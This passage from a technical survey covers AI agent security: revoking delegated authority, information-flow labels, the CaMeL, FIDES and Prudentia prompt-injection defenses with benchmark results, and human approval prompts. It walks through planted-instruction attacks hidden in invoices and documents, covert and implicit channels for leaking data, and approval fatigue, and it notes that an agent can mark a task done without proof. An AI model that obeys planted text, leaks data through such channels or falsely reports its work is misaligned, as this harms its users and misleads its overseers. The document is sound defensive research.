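Enforcing a limit on total purchases requires a record that the agents share. Before buying, a shopping agent reserves the single permitted purchase in that record, which leaves none for the other agent. Checking and reserving must happen in one indivisible step, or both agents could find one purchase remaining and take it. Macaroons become less convenient as a result, because an agent can no longer act on its token alone.

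Retries can break the limit too. If a shop doesn't answer in time, the agent may order again even though the first order went through. Online services commonly prevent this by giving every attempt at an order the same identifier, so the shop can recognize a repeat. An ordinary program repeats its request unchanged, but an agent may react to the delay by choosing a different product or another shop. The second request no longer matches the first, and a different shop has no record of the first order.

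Attenuation also can't ensure that an agent uses a narrow permission for its intended purpose. The sub-agent could obey all three caveats and still return a false total. It could also include the stranger's instruction in its report to the assistant, which has permission to send mail. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a similar case with coding agents, in which a document contains an instruction to push a repository's contents to production. The agent reading it can only read documents, but the push could still happen if the coordinating agent delegated repository access to a coding agent.

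*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, describes a related risk in long chains. Each agent may carry out any request that doesn't break a firm rule, so a small misunderstanding at the start can pass down the whole chain. The paper proposes that agents question requests that are permitted but ambiguous. This could catch honest mistakes, but it depends on the judgment of the same models that planted text can mislead.

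### Taking authority back

At 10:04 Ana changes her mind and wants the sub-agent to stop. The simplest method is to wait until its macaroon expires at 10:10. Expiry needs no communication. A shorter lifetime reduces the wait but requires more renewals.

A revocation list is faster. The file service keeps a list of withdrawn tokens and checks it on every request. If many servers check tokens, each needs an up-to-date copy of the list. If the service stores K in a database, it can also delete K, but every macaroon derived from K then stops working, including the assistant's own.

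Macaroons offer a third method, in which the holder must fetch fresh proof that the grant still stands. When the harness creates the sub-agent's macaroon, it adds a caveat that names a separate checking service. The harness also generates a new key and encrypts one copy for the checking service and another for the file service. Until Ana cancels the grant, the checking service uses this key to sign proofs that each last perhaps a few seconds. The file service verifies each proof with its own copy of the key, so the two services need no direct relationship.

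Some delay remains whenever services store answers or messages take time to arrive. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, suggest budgeting for it as

v × (TTL + δ),

where v is the rate at which an agent acts, TTL is how long a service relies on a stored answer, and δ is how long news of the revocation takes to arrive. With two requests per second, a stored answer that lasts ten seconds and a delay of five seconds, the sub-agent could make 30 more requests. That is enough to read all twelve invoices twice.

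### Cutting one link

Revocation is harder when several agents share a helper. Suppose Ana also has a bookkeeping agent, and both it and the assistant have delegated invoice reading to the same reader. The reader passes scanned pages to an extractor run by another company:

```
Ana -> assistant  -> reader -> extractor
Ana -> bookkeeper -> reader
```

Ana withdraws the assistant's delegation to the reader. A system that revokes the reader and everything below it would also stop the bookkeeper's work, though nobody withdrew the bookkeeper's delegation. A system that follows delegations only within Ana's company can revoke too little. If the bookkeeper's link did not exist, the reader and the extractor should both lose access, but the extractor would keep it.

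VERA gives an exact rule. Let G be the graph of delegations for a particular permission and reach(G) the agents that a chain connects to a trusted starting point such as Ana. Withdrawing link e should remove the authority of

T(e) = reach(G) \ reach(G \ {e}),

which is the set of agents whose every chain passed through e. Here the set is empty, because the reader still has a chain through the bookkeeper.

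If Ana withdraws both links to the reader, the system has to remove them together and then recalculate which agents still have a chain. If it evaluates each withdrawal separately, it revokes nobody because the other chain is still intact, even though removing both links leaves the reader and the extractor with no chain. In a test with 39,991 sets of links in random graphs, combining the separate results missed at least one agent that should have lost its authority in about 21 percent of cases.

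The extractor's company should be able to check the result without trusting Ana or seeing her entire graph. VERA therefore supplies signed evidence, which includes an intact chain for each agent that keeps its authority and a signed list of every delegation accepted by each agent that loses it. The list prevents a dishonest sender from leaving out the bookkeeper's link to make the reader appear to have lost its authority. A signed roster of all the agents prevents the sender from omitting an agent.

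Liu and colleagues replayed 1,960 withdrawals on workflows built with LangGraph, a framework for multi-agent programs. Revoking everything below the link gave the same set as VERA's rule in 35.7 percent of cases, and revoking only within one organization did so in 49.0 percent. The researchers designed the workflows and used VERA's rule as the standard, so these figures don't show how often real systems go wrong. But shared helpers do seem to be common. Of 47 graphs extracted from 28 outside applications, 31 contained an agent with more than one parent.

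For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the affected set took about 2 milliseconds, and checking the signed evidence took about 464 milliseconds. A service does this work once per revocation rather than on every tool call.

The rule fits only cases where one surviving chain is enough. It doesn't suit a payment that needs two approvals, because losing either one should end the authority. It is also wrong if Ana thinks an attacker controls the reader, because she would then want to stop the reader itself, even if others rely on it.

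### What revocation cannot undo

By 10:04 the reader has opened nine of the twelve invoices. Revoking its access can stop it from opening the other three, but the text of the nine is already in its prompt, perhaps in the assistant's, and the extraction company may have copies too. Controlling what happens to that text requires rules about data rather than about access to the folder.

An action may also be under way when authority is revoked. If the assistant has already given the mail provider a message to deliver at 10:30, revoking the assistant's credential does not stop the delivery. Someone has to ask the provider to cancel it, and once the message reaches the accountant, nobody can take back what it disclosed. Zhou and Zhang conclude that the meaning of revocation has to depend on how far each operation has progressed.

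Sometimes nobody knows how far an action has gone when permission for it is withdrawn. If the printer order times out and Ana then withdraws permission to buy, the withdrawal blocks a second attempt but doesn't reveal whether the first succeeded. The shared record should keep the purchase reserved until the shop confirms whether the order went through. Otherwise the assistant might later treat it as unused and buy another printer under a new grant.

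### Current designs compared

Designs for agent chains differ in how much they narrow authority and in how far they reach beyond one organization. OAuth transaction tokens work within a single trust domain, such as one company's servers, where an outside request may set off a series of internal calls. *Transaction Tokens* (Kasselman, 2026), an Internet-Draft, specifies a token that carries the identities of the user and the calling program, along with the authorization context, through the whole series, so the last server can still establish that the request began with Ana. The token's contents cannot change, so it preserves context rather than narrowing authority at each step. An extension, *Transaction Tokens For Agents* (IETF, 2026), adds one field for the agent performing the action and another for the person or system that started it. An agent operating independently may leave out the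 second field, and the token then identifies no one behind the agent.

The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google introduced in 2025, connects agents from different vendors. Each agent publishes a card listing its abilities, which other agents use to find it, send it tasks and follow their progress. A2A standardizes authentication and a set of broad scopes. According to Tomašev and colleagues, its designers focused more on coordination than on defense against hostile agents. A2A has no standard place to attach a chain of signatures, and an agent can mark a task as completed without proving that it did the work. With A2A, the extractor could confirm that the reader was calling, but it would need another mechanism to check that the reader's authority came from Ana and how each step had narrowed it.

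AgentCap's gateway checks the whole chain, from the last agent's token back to the first. It verifies each signature and each narrowing, and checks whether anyone has revoked a token. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao measured a median of 151.4 microseconds to check a three-level chain. In two small scenarios, AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in an unrelated session. But a child token's action and resource have to match its parent's exactly, so an assistant with a token for all of Ana's files couldn't derive one for the invoice folder alone, which it could do with a macaroon.

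*Overlaying Governance* stores delegations in a live graph rather than in tokens, using an open-source system modeled on Zanzibar. An agent may open a folder only if some person has permission to open it, a valid chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has an active session in the folder's scope. Ibrahim and Li prove that their rules never grant access unless all three conditions hold. Deleting a delegation therefore ends the agent's access at the next check, unless another valid chain remains.

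In the basic model, the chain itself does little to narrow authority. It establishes that the reader works for Ana, and the scope of the reader's session determines which of her folders it can open. If the harness starts that session with a scope covering the whole business, the reader can open everything in the business that Ana can, even if the assistant meant to pass on very little access.

In the largest test, with about 786,000 relations, adding agents to the graph raised the median check time from 5.3 to 6.8 milliseconds. The mean more than doubled, so a minority of checks became much slower.

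*Intelligent AI Delegation* has the broadest scope, but it is a proposal without an implementation or measurements. It suggests tokens based on macaroons, such as one that allows read-only access to a single project folder. Separate rules would limit which permissions an agent may pass on, since an agent can be competent at a task and still be a poor judge of other agents. At set points in a long chain, an agent would have to accept liability for everything further down or stop and ask a person for renewed authority. If an agent's reputation suddenly fell, the system would cancel active tokens along the whole chain. Where agents share helpers, this cancellation would need a rule like VERA's to avoid stopping unrelated work.

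| Design | What it ties together | What it relies on |
|---|---|---|
| Transaction tokens | User, calling program and context of one request | A single token service for the trust domain |
| A2A | A task and the agents exchanging it | Other mechanisms to narrow authority and verify results |
| AgentCap | Agent, session, action, resource and limits | A sound policy, and a gateway that no call can bypass |
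| VERA | Signed links between agents | Honest lists of accepted delegations, and another system to deliver revocations |
| *Overlaying Governance* | A person's permission, a delegation chain and a session | A central engine with accurate relations, consulted before every action |
| *Intelligent AI Delegation* | A resource and the restrictions added along the chain | Services that adopt the proposed tokens |

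If one organization runs every agent, the live graph makes withdrawal easiest, because a single deletion applies everywhere. An outside company's agents may never consult that graph. Ana can still limit what they do with her files by giving them macaroons, because her file service checks every request. But she has to rely on the other company to control what its agents do on its own systems.

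## Information flow: what may be done with data once read

The extraction company still has the invoices it received even after Ana revokes its access. Lampson's *A Note on the Confinement Problem* (1973) described the same problem on a single shared computer. A customer gives data to another person's program, which needs the data to do its work but could also send it to the program's owner. Unlike a wrong answer, a leak usually leaves the customer with no evidence.

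### The confinement problem

Lampson wanted to constrain a program so that it could transmit information only to its caller. He listed several ways in which a program could leak data to its owner:

- It remembers the data until its owner next calls it.
- It writes the data to a file that its owner can read, or sends him a message.
- It encodes the data in its bill, which the owner has to see.
- It opens and closes a file that the owner's program is also trying to open, so that each success or failure conveys one bit.
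- It alternates between heavy computing and heavy disk use, and the owner's program measures the effect on the machine's speed.

Lampson called the effect on the machine's speed a covert channel, a path not intended to carry information. Complete isolation would close every such path, along with all others, but it would also prevent the program from making requests to the operating system. He proposed that a confined program should call only programs that the customer trusts or that the system also confines. To block covert channels, the system would have to control the load that the program puts on the machine, perhaps by slowing the program down or adding pointless disk accesses. Because this could waste computing resources, Lampson suggested that some customers might accept a limit on how fast data can leak.

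Ana can't confine a program that runs on the extraction company's computers, so under Lampson's rule she should send it the invoices only if she trusts it.

### Rules for secrecy and integrity

The US military also needed explicit rules for classified documents so that people with different clearances could share a computer. Van Vleck's *B2 Security Evaluation* traces models of these rules to research led by Roger Schell. The best known is the Bell-LaPadula model, which began with Bell and LaPadula's *Secure Computer Systems* (1973).

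The model gives every file and every running program a level, such as secret or top secret. Denning, in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), summarizes how a system based on it controls reading and writing. If L(x) is the level of x, then:

- program p may read file a only if L(a) ≤ L(p)
- program p may write to file b only if L(p) ≤ L(b).

Together these give L(a) ≤ L(b), so no program can move information to a lower level, whatever its code does. Anderson's Trojan-horse text editor could still copy a user's secret files, but only to places that an attacker without secret clearance couldn't read.

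*Lattice-Based Access Control Models* (Sandhu, 1993) explains that the rule against writing to a lower level applies to the programs a person runs, not to the person. Otherwise, an officer with top-secret clearance could never write an ordinary memo. The officer can log in at a lower level and write the memo there, but can't open top-secret files during that session.

Kenneth Biba later reversed the rules to protect integrity, which means keeping data free from improper changes. If I(x) is the integrity level of x, program p may read a only if I(a) ≥ I(p), and may write to b only if I(b) ≤ I(p). In a payroll system, the secrecy rules keep an employee from learning the boss's salary, while Biba's rules keep the employee from raising his own salary by editing a file that the payroll program reads.

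### Combining labels

A single scale of levels is too simple when different data have different restrictions. Denning replaced it with a set of labels, a relation A → B meaning that information labeled A may flow to a place labeled B, and an operation A ⊕ B that gives the label for a combination of the two. The combined label is the least restrictive one that meets the restrictions of both sources. The labels form a mathematical lattice. For example, a report combining a medical record with a financial record gets the label {medical, financial} and may flow only to places that have both labels.

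A label can also list the people who may read the data. Combining two sources then means taking the intersection of their lists. Suppose Ana's assistant draws on the twelve invoices and on a private note about disputed bills:

- Ana, her colleagues Ben and Carla, and the supplier who sent it may read each invoice.
- Only Ana and Ben may read the note.

The only people on all twelve invoices' lists are Ana, Ben and Carla, so the summary's list is

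{Ana, Ben, Carla} ∩ {Ana, Ben} = {Ana, Ben}.

Software can block any email unless every recipient is on this list. It will then block sending the summary to the stranger, even though he may read the seventh invoice, which he wrote. It will also block sending it to Carla, because the summary might reveal something from the note. The accountant is not on the list either, so a strict rule also blocks the email Ana asked for.

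Integrity labels combine in the opposite way. If each label lists everyone who could have written the data, the summary's list is the union of its sources' lists. That list includes the stranger, so the summary is untrusted.

Labels also have to account for information that no statement copies. Denning gives this short program, in which a is secret:

```
b := false; c := false
if not a then c := true
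if not c then b := true
```

Suppose the system marks a variable secret whenever a statement that depends on a secret condition changes it. If a is true, the second line changes nothing, so c stays public. The third line then sets b to true, and b stays public. If a is false, c becomes true and secret, the third line changes nothing, and b remains false and public. In both cases b ends up equal to a but labeled public, because the system does not track the information revealed when a statement does not run.

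Denning called this an implicit flow. To solve it, she had a compiler find every variable that a branch could change and raise that variable's label whether or not the branch runs. The compiler must have the program's code in advance, which isn't possible when an agent decides each step as it goes.

### Why strict labels were hard to use

Some early systems raised a running program's label to cover everything it had read, and never lowered it. After a program read one secret file, everything it wrote was labeled secret. When an agent reads from many sources, every piece of data can end up with every label, a problem that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls label explosion.

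The number of possible labels also grows quickly. Four secrecy levels and eight project categories give 1,024 combinations, though Sandhu cites an example based on military practice that needed only 21. According to Cryptosmith's *MLS Introduction*, systems with several levels of secrecy rarely satisfied their most demanding military customers. They were expensive to develop and had few buyers, so their features did not reach commercial products.

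Organizations also need exceptions, such as publishing a secret report after an approved process removes the sensitive parts. Information can then flow from "secret" to "sanitizer" and from "sanitizer" to "public", but not directly from "secret" to "public". In a lattice, two consecutive permitted flows imply that the direct flow is also permitted, so Sandhu says designers usually treat such cases as exceptions outside the lattice.

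Declassification is an exception that releases data to someone the data's label excludes, as when Ana lets her accountant have the summary. Endorsement, as in Rajani and colleagues' system, lets untrusted data influence a decision normally reserved for trusted data. Both exceptions are unsafe if an untrusted party can trigger them. Robust declassification requires that untrusted data not influence the decision to release something.

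Labels do not stop leaks through covert channels, which Denning explicitly set aside. Wei and Xiong likewise do not guarantee that their architecture prevents a compromised model from leaking data this way. Designers can still limit the rate of leakage, as Lampson suggested, but even a slow channel can carry a password.

### Data may inform a decision without authorizing it

Ana needs both kinds of rule. The secrecy rule stops the invoices from reaching the stranger, even if the model has followed his instruction. The integrity rule stops his text from determining the recipient of any email, including one with no secret data.

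Biba's rules, applied strictly, would prevent a program trusted to send Ana's mail from reading a stranger's invoice, and so from summarizing it. A more useful rule would let the program use data in a decision without treating that data as a source of authority. It could include the amount from the seventh invoice in the summary, but could not add a recipient on the basis of the invoice's text.

Wei and Xiong assign each source one of three roles. "Data" can supply content, "evidence" can settle a choice that the user's grant left open, and "authority" can change the grant. The role depends on where the text came from, so a sentence in an invoice has the invoice's role even if it is labeled as coming from Ana.

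They also prove a limit on what data can do. Let G be the effects that Ana has granted and κ(c) all the effects that a tool call c could have. Ordinary software allows the call only if

κ(c) ⊆ G.

An invoice can influence which call the model proposes, but it can't change G, which reaches the software through a separate, signed channel, so no text in an invoice can cause a permitted effect outside G. The proof assumes that every effect passes through such a check and that κ(c) leaves nothing out. The check doesn't prevent bad choices within G. If Ana allows mail to both her accountant and Ben, planted text might still lead the model to send the summary to the wrong one.

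A system that restricts the form of an answer must still check who may give it. Zhou and Zhang give the example of a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for release and accepts only "yes" or "no". Although the answer is a single bit, a "yes" can cause confidential data to be sent outside the organization.

### When the right address is in an untrusted document

Suppose Ana's accountant has just changed firms. The accountant's new email address isn't in Ana's address book and appears only on the accountant's bill, which Ben filed as the twelfth invoice. The address is correct, but the software has no more reason to trust it than the address in the seventh invoice.

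If the assistant could use any address that a document described as the accountant's, this email would go through, but so would one to the stranger if he wrote "accountant's new address" above his own. Under the rule that data may inform but not authorize, the software has to block this email, even though sending it would be right.

The bill is still useful, because the assistant can show Ana the address and ask her to confirm it, or look for a match in a directory that she already trusts to identify people. The software could also accept the address if the accountant signed the bill with a key that Ana already had on record. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* similarly suggests using signatures to justify less restrictive labels for documents from a verified source. In each case, the trust comes from outside the text of the bill. If none of these checks is available, even a legitimate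 task has to wait.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), builds this separation into an agent. It develops the dual-LLM pattern, which Simon Willison proposed in 2023. As *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) explains, a privileged model can use tools but never receives untrusted data, while a quarantined model reads untrusted data but has no tools.

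For Ana's task, CaMeL would work as follows:

1. The privileged model receives Ana's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program.
2. A custom interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It reads the invoices and stores their text in variables without showing it to the privileged model.
3. When the program needs a figure from an invoice, the interpreter gives the text to the quarantined model, which has to answer in a set format.
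4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and permitted readers. A value calculated from others takes on the restrictions of them all.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy.

In simplified form, the program might be:

```
recipient = address_book("accountant")
total = 0
for file in list_files("invoices"):
    total = total + quarantined("amount due", read(file), number)
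send_email(recipient, total)
```

The planted instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which can't send anything. At worst it makes that model report a false amount, so the accountant gets the wrong total.

Keeping the plan away from untrusted text would not be enough without the labels. If the address book had no entry, the privileged model might write a program that asks the quarantined model to find the accountant's address in the invoices. The stranger could then supply his own address without changing the program. The interpreter can stop the email only because the address is labeled untrusted.

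The CaMeL paper reports that the system completed 77 percent of AgentDojo tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84 percent for an undefended agent. The guarantees limit an attacker's influence over which tools the agent calls and where data go, but they do not ensure that the quarantined model's output is accurate.

### FIDES: hiding text until the agent needs it

CaMeL's privileged model has to plan without the results of its tool calls. Microsoft's FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025), lets the model choose its steps one at a time, as an ordinary agent does.

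FIDES keeps one label for the planning model's whole prompt, which starts out trusted. When a tool returns untrusted data, FIDES stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass the variable to another tool or query a quarantined model about it. It can also read the variable's contents, but the whole prompt then becomes untrusted, which restricts later tool calls.

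Ordinary code checks each call against two basic policies:

- **Trusted action:** nothing untrusted may have influenced the decision to make the call, or any argument that the policy protects.
- **Permitted flow:** everyone who receives the data must be on their list of permitted readers.

In Ana's case, the planning model would call the tool that reads the invoices and receive a variable. It would have the quarantined model write a summary into a second variable, then request to send that variable to the accountant. The call satisfies the trusted-action policy because the decision to send and the recipient's address are trusted, even though the message is not.

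Ana's request fails the permitted-flow policy because the accountant isn't on the invoices' list of readers. Costa and colleagues let a system require either policy or both. If the mail tool accepts a call that satisfies either one, Ana's request serves as a controlled release. The planted instruction fails both, because the planning model's prompt is untrusted once it has opened the invoice, and the stranger isn't a permitted reader of the folder.

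Sometimes the plan has to depend on the data. Costa and colleagues describe an agent that should create a calendar event only if an email asks for a meeting. The planning model queries the quarantined model about whether the email does so, and the answer is restricted to "true" or "false". The planning model then passes the meeting details along in a variable without reading them. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a policy can allow one untrusted bit but block an untrusted paragraph. Zhou and Zhang's release example shows why the policy must also depend on what the bit controls.

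FIDES tracks data that move directly from one place to another, but not all implicit flows. Suppose planted text leads an agent to open one web page if Ana is behind on her payments and another if she isn't. Neither request contains anything from the invoices, but the owner of the pages learns whether she is behind. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would largely mean barring an agent from any publicly visible action once it had read something secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal language for agent programs, covers these implicit flows. It argues that FIDES's guarantee is weakest where data and control are interchangeable, as they can be for a language model, because control flow can then leak data efficiently.

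### What FIDES prevents and what it costs

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. An ordinary agent without policy checks carried out 152 attacks, excluding cases that the benchmark had misjudged. FIDES carried out 21 with its policy checks off and none with them on.

The ordinary agent also carried out none once it had labels and policy checks, so the checks account for the complete protection. FIDES's variables help an agent do more work under those checks. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking it:

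| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Workplace chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Across the four areas, FIDES completed an average of about 50 percent of tasks, and the unprotected agent about 84 percent. FIDES failed some tasks because its policies are meant to block them. It failed others because GPT-4o confused variable names or opened data it didn't need. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's score on the travel tasks from 41 to 68 percent. Current models are much more capable than either, so they probably make fewer of these mistakes, but they still can't complete tasks that the policies forbid.

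The result of zero successful attacks also depended on unusually good labels. The researchers marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, but people running real agents don't know in advance all the places where attackers will put their text.

### Planning around the restrictions

In FIDES, the planning model isn't given the policies, so it may open a variable even though doing so will block its next step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) presents Prudentia, a system that shows the model the labels and policies, and has it justify opening a variable and list the calls it plans to make afterwards.

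Prudentia can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data. Suppose an email lists ten errands that each need a restricted tool. If the model opens the email without an endorsement, its prompt becomes untrusted and the user has to approve ten calls. If the user endorses the email first, the model can run all ten errands after that one approval. But an endorsement covers everything in the data. If Ana endorsed the seventh invoice without noticing the small print, the planted instruction would become trusted too.

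Kolluri and colleagues measured how many AgentDojo tasks each agent could complete without asking a person anything. With the model o3-mini, the figures were 24.3 percent for an ordinary agent that needed approval for every consequential action, 50.1 percent for FIDES and 59.1 percent for Prudentia. With o4-mini, Prudentia needed about 19 human decisions over the whole benchmark, compared with about 37 for FIDES, but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2 percent versus 75.7 percent). The researchers assumed that people would approve every legitimate action and stop every attack, so the results do not measure how well people make these decisions.

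Prudentia blocked every attack in WASP, the set of attacks on web agents also used to test ceLLMate, and never needed human intervention. The user's only tasks were to post a comment or upvote a post, neither of which required the model to read untrusted text.

Other systems from 2026 extend the approach. According to Zhou and Zhang, multi-CaMeL lets several agents work together by sending trusted instructions and tool data through separate channels, and SPIDES applies labels to the parts of a web page. *Language-Based Agent Control* relaxes the dual-LLM pattern by giving tools to the sub-agent that handles untrusted data. The sub-agent's labels restrict its tool calls only after it has read such data.

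### Can the labels be accurate?

Even a check that works correctly gives the wrong result if the data has the wrong label. If Ana's system labels any file that a colleague adds to the folder as trusted, the seventh invoice will get that label, because a colleague filed it. Costa and colleagues used an email's sender and recipients to infer who may read it, although someone may have shared it more widely.

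In one banking task, an agent using FIDES had to change the user's password if it found a suspicious transaction. The transaction's description was untrusted, so FIDES hid it, but the amount counted as trusted. The agent judged a large payment suspicious and changed the password. This broke no policy, but a stranger who can make such a payment can influence the agent through the amount alone.

The usual reply is to label data by their original source and treat anything of unknown origin as untrusted, so that a missing label usually blocks a useful task instead of allowing a harmful one. Some email can already be labeled this way because mail servers can authenticate the sender's address. Labeling by source worsens label explosion, however, because a language model's answer normally takes on the labels of everything in its prompt.

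Researchers have proposed ways to make the labels less restrictive. One method, which Costa and colleagues mention but don't use, finds a smaller set of messages that produces a similar answer, then generates the answer again from those messages alone. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* suggests labels that estimate how much information about each source an answer contains. Estimates are more flexible than fixed labels, but a system that relies on them can't give the same guarantee.

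Labels also depend on assumptions about who is honest. CaMeL, FIDES and Prudentia all trust the user, the planning model and the tools. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) considers attackers who send misleading queries to the agent directly. It argues that FIDES is vulnerable because a language model enforces its policies, but Costa and colleagues describe the checks as ordinary code. FIDES does, however, trust a user's message by default, so an agent that takes requests from the public would need different labels.

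### When the plan depends on a document

Many ordinary tasks require an agent to base its actions on what it reads. Costa and colleagues classify about 43 percent of AgentDojo's chat tasks and 44 percent of its banking tasks, but only 5 percent of its office tasks, as requiring the agent to observe data before it can choose its actions. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to read a file and carry out the instructions in it. FIDES blocks most of these because its policies cannot distinguish a payment that depends on an untrusted file from a successful prompt injection.

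Designers can let documents influence an agent's actions within limits. Ana could let her assistant choose from a short list of actions, such as "add to summary" and "mark as disputed", based on each invoice's contents. The quarantined model would output only its choice. The stranger could still cause a wrong choice, but he couldn't add "send the folder" to the list. Zhou and Zhang similarly suggest that an agent may follow the instructions in a manager's task list, but only within a bounded set of actions that someone has authorized in advance.

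This doesn't help if Ana wants the assistant to follow any instructions in a document. She would be giving whoever wrote the document authority over her assistant, and labels could only identify the writer.

### Who writes the policies?

Someone has to decide which tools are consequential, which arguments need protection and how to label each tool's results. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026) adds that researchers still lack principled rules for relaxing labels when that is safe, and that tracking information can slow an agent considerably.

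A few policies can be enough. Costa and colleagues used three generic ones for all of AgentDojo, and Kolluri and colleagues think the two basic policies cover most practical situations. A developer could sort the tools once, so users wouldn't have to write rules for every task.

Labeling the data takes more work, but some of the information can come from existing permissions. Ana's folder already has an access control list, so software can label every invoice with the names on that list as its permitted readers. The list doesn't indicate that the accountant should get a summary, so that information has to come from Ana's request. The request can authorize the release because the contents of the invoices didn't influence it.

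## Approval: what a person's consent authorizes

Ana's request authorizes a summary for her accountant, but if the accountant's new address appears only on an untrusted bill, the assistant has to ask Ana about it. Zhou and Zhang call her answer an approval, meaning an explicit confirmation by the user or a designated reviewer that permits a sensitive operation or expands a grant.

A grant sets out what the agent may do and on what conditions. Ana makes it before the assistant has read anything, when she can't foresee the details. She gives an approval when the assistant proposes a particular action, so she can consider its details. But by then the assistant has read the stranger's invoice and may be proposing an action the stranger suggested in it. An "always allow" button turns her approval of one action into a grant for all similar ones.

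### What a valid approval needs

Suppose the harness shows Ana a box with the words "Your assistant wants to send email. Allow?" Her "yes" is a sound basis for sending a message only if four things are true:

- She can see what will happen. This box shows neither the recipient nor the attachments, so it looks the same for the summary and for the theft.
- She understands it. Even if the box showed an address and twelve file names, she would have to recognize the address as a stranger's and realize that the files contain her suppliers' bank details.
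- She can refuse. If "deny" ends the whole task an hour before the accountant's deadline, she is under pressure to agree. She should be able to reject the attachments and still send the summary.
- The software does exactly what she approved. If the assistant can change the recipient after she clicks, she has approved one message and the mail service sends another. Checking for a match wouldn't help with this box, because every email matches the words "send email".

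Phones put Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability to a large practical test.

### Android's install screen

Early versions of Android listed all the permissions an app requested on the last screen before installation. The user could accept them all or cancel. Felt, Ha and colleagues (2012), in *Android Permissions*, studied how people used this screen. They surveyed 308 Android users recruited through advertisements inside apps. They also watched 25 people install a coupon app on their own phones, without telling them that the study was about security.

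In both groups, about 17 percent looked at the permissions. Among the people the researchers watched, 42 percent didn't know that the screen listed any, and three said they used to look but had stopped. The survey included three multiple-choice questions about what particular permissions allowed, and only 8 of the 302 people who answered all three got them all right. An answer counted as right only if it included every correct choice and no wrong ones. About half of the answers included at least one correct choice.

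In another test, which closely resembles Ana's prompt, the researchers opened the permission list of an app that each participant had recently used and asked whether the app could send text messages without the participant's knowledge. Only 9 of the 25 answered correctly, which was no better than guessing. Of the four whose apps could send messages, three said theirs couldn't. Eleven of the other 21 thought theirs could, some because the apps had internet access. To be sure that an app can't do something, a user would have to know which of Android's 134 permissions covers it.

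Felt and colleagues recommended that warnings describe risks rather than resources, and that Android stop showing warnings about harmless permissions. They also found that 20 percent of the people they observed knew about the permission list and understood it fairly well. This minority could protect other users by writing reviews of suspicious apps. Ana can't rely on that help, because her assistant's email goes out once and nobody else will have reviewed it.

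### Asking at the moment of use

Phones later began asking for permission when an app first tried to use a resource, so that people could judge the request by what they were doing at the time. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2015), in *Android Permissions Remystified*, examined whether one answer would suit later requests. They gave 36 people modified phones for a week. The phones recorded every use of a permission and took screenshots during some of the sensitive ones, but didn't interrupt anyone. Participants then reviewed their screenshots and said which requests they would have blocked.

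Participants would have blocked 149 of 423 permission requests, or 35 percent. Asking about every request was impractical, because apps used the 12 most sensitive permissions an average of 213 times an hour. But asking only once worked poorly, because when participants judged the same app and permission twice, their first decision matched the later one only 51.3 percent of the time. Agreement rose to 83.5 percent among requests where the app was either visible both times or hidden both times.

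The participants were therefore judging the circumstances as well as the app. Ana might be happy for her assistant to send email while she is working with it, but not while it sorts new invoices overnight. If the system remembered her "yes", it would allow both. The study was small, and people reviewing screenshots have more time to think than people interrupted by a prompt while working.

### Wearing people down

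Attackers exploit the interruptions that approval prompts cause. Many organizations protect accounts with multifactor authentication (MFA), which requires a password and a further confirmation, often a tap on "approve" on the user's phone. *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes an attack called MFA fatigue. An attacker who has the password triggers repeated prompts, sometimes hundreds, until the user approves one by mistake or to make them stop.

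According to Uber's *Security update* (2022), an attacker got into its systems in September 2022 by repeatedly trying to log in as a contractor, who received an approval request each time and eventually accepted one. The attacker then reached other employees' accounts and several internal systems, and took information from a tool the finance team used to manage invoices.

In *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks*, Weinert (2022) reported Microsoft's finding that about 1 percent of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, an attacker with 10,000 stolen passwords could expect to get into about 100 accounts by sending each user one prompt.

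CISA and Microsoft both recommended number matching as the remedy. The login screen shows a number, and the user has to type it into the phone. A user who didn't start the login doesn't have the number. Weinert wrote that number matching, combined with showing the app and the location of the login, eliminated these attacks in Microsoft's studies with customers.

Number matching ties an approval to one login. It would protect Ana less, because she started the task herself. Her harness could show her a number for the stranger's email as easily as for the accountant's, and she would type it in.

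### How people approve a coding agent's actions

NIST compares agents that ask too often to these attacks. Most published figures on how people answer agents' requests concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approve 93 percent of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published in August 2026, put the figure at 97 percent.

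Most of the commands are probably harmless, so these rates don't prove carelessness. The August article describes a more informative experiment, in which Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most developers, and Anthropic was making a case for replacing the prompts. Even so, the decline is consistent with fatigue.

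A sandbox reduces the number of approval prompts because the agent doesn't need to ask about actions that can't reach anything outside the sandbox. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reported 84 percent fewer prompts in the company's own use. In May 2026 Anthropic wrote that the more approvals people see, the less attention they pay to each one, and that it had put most of its engineering effort into limiting what agents can reach.

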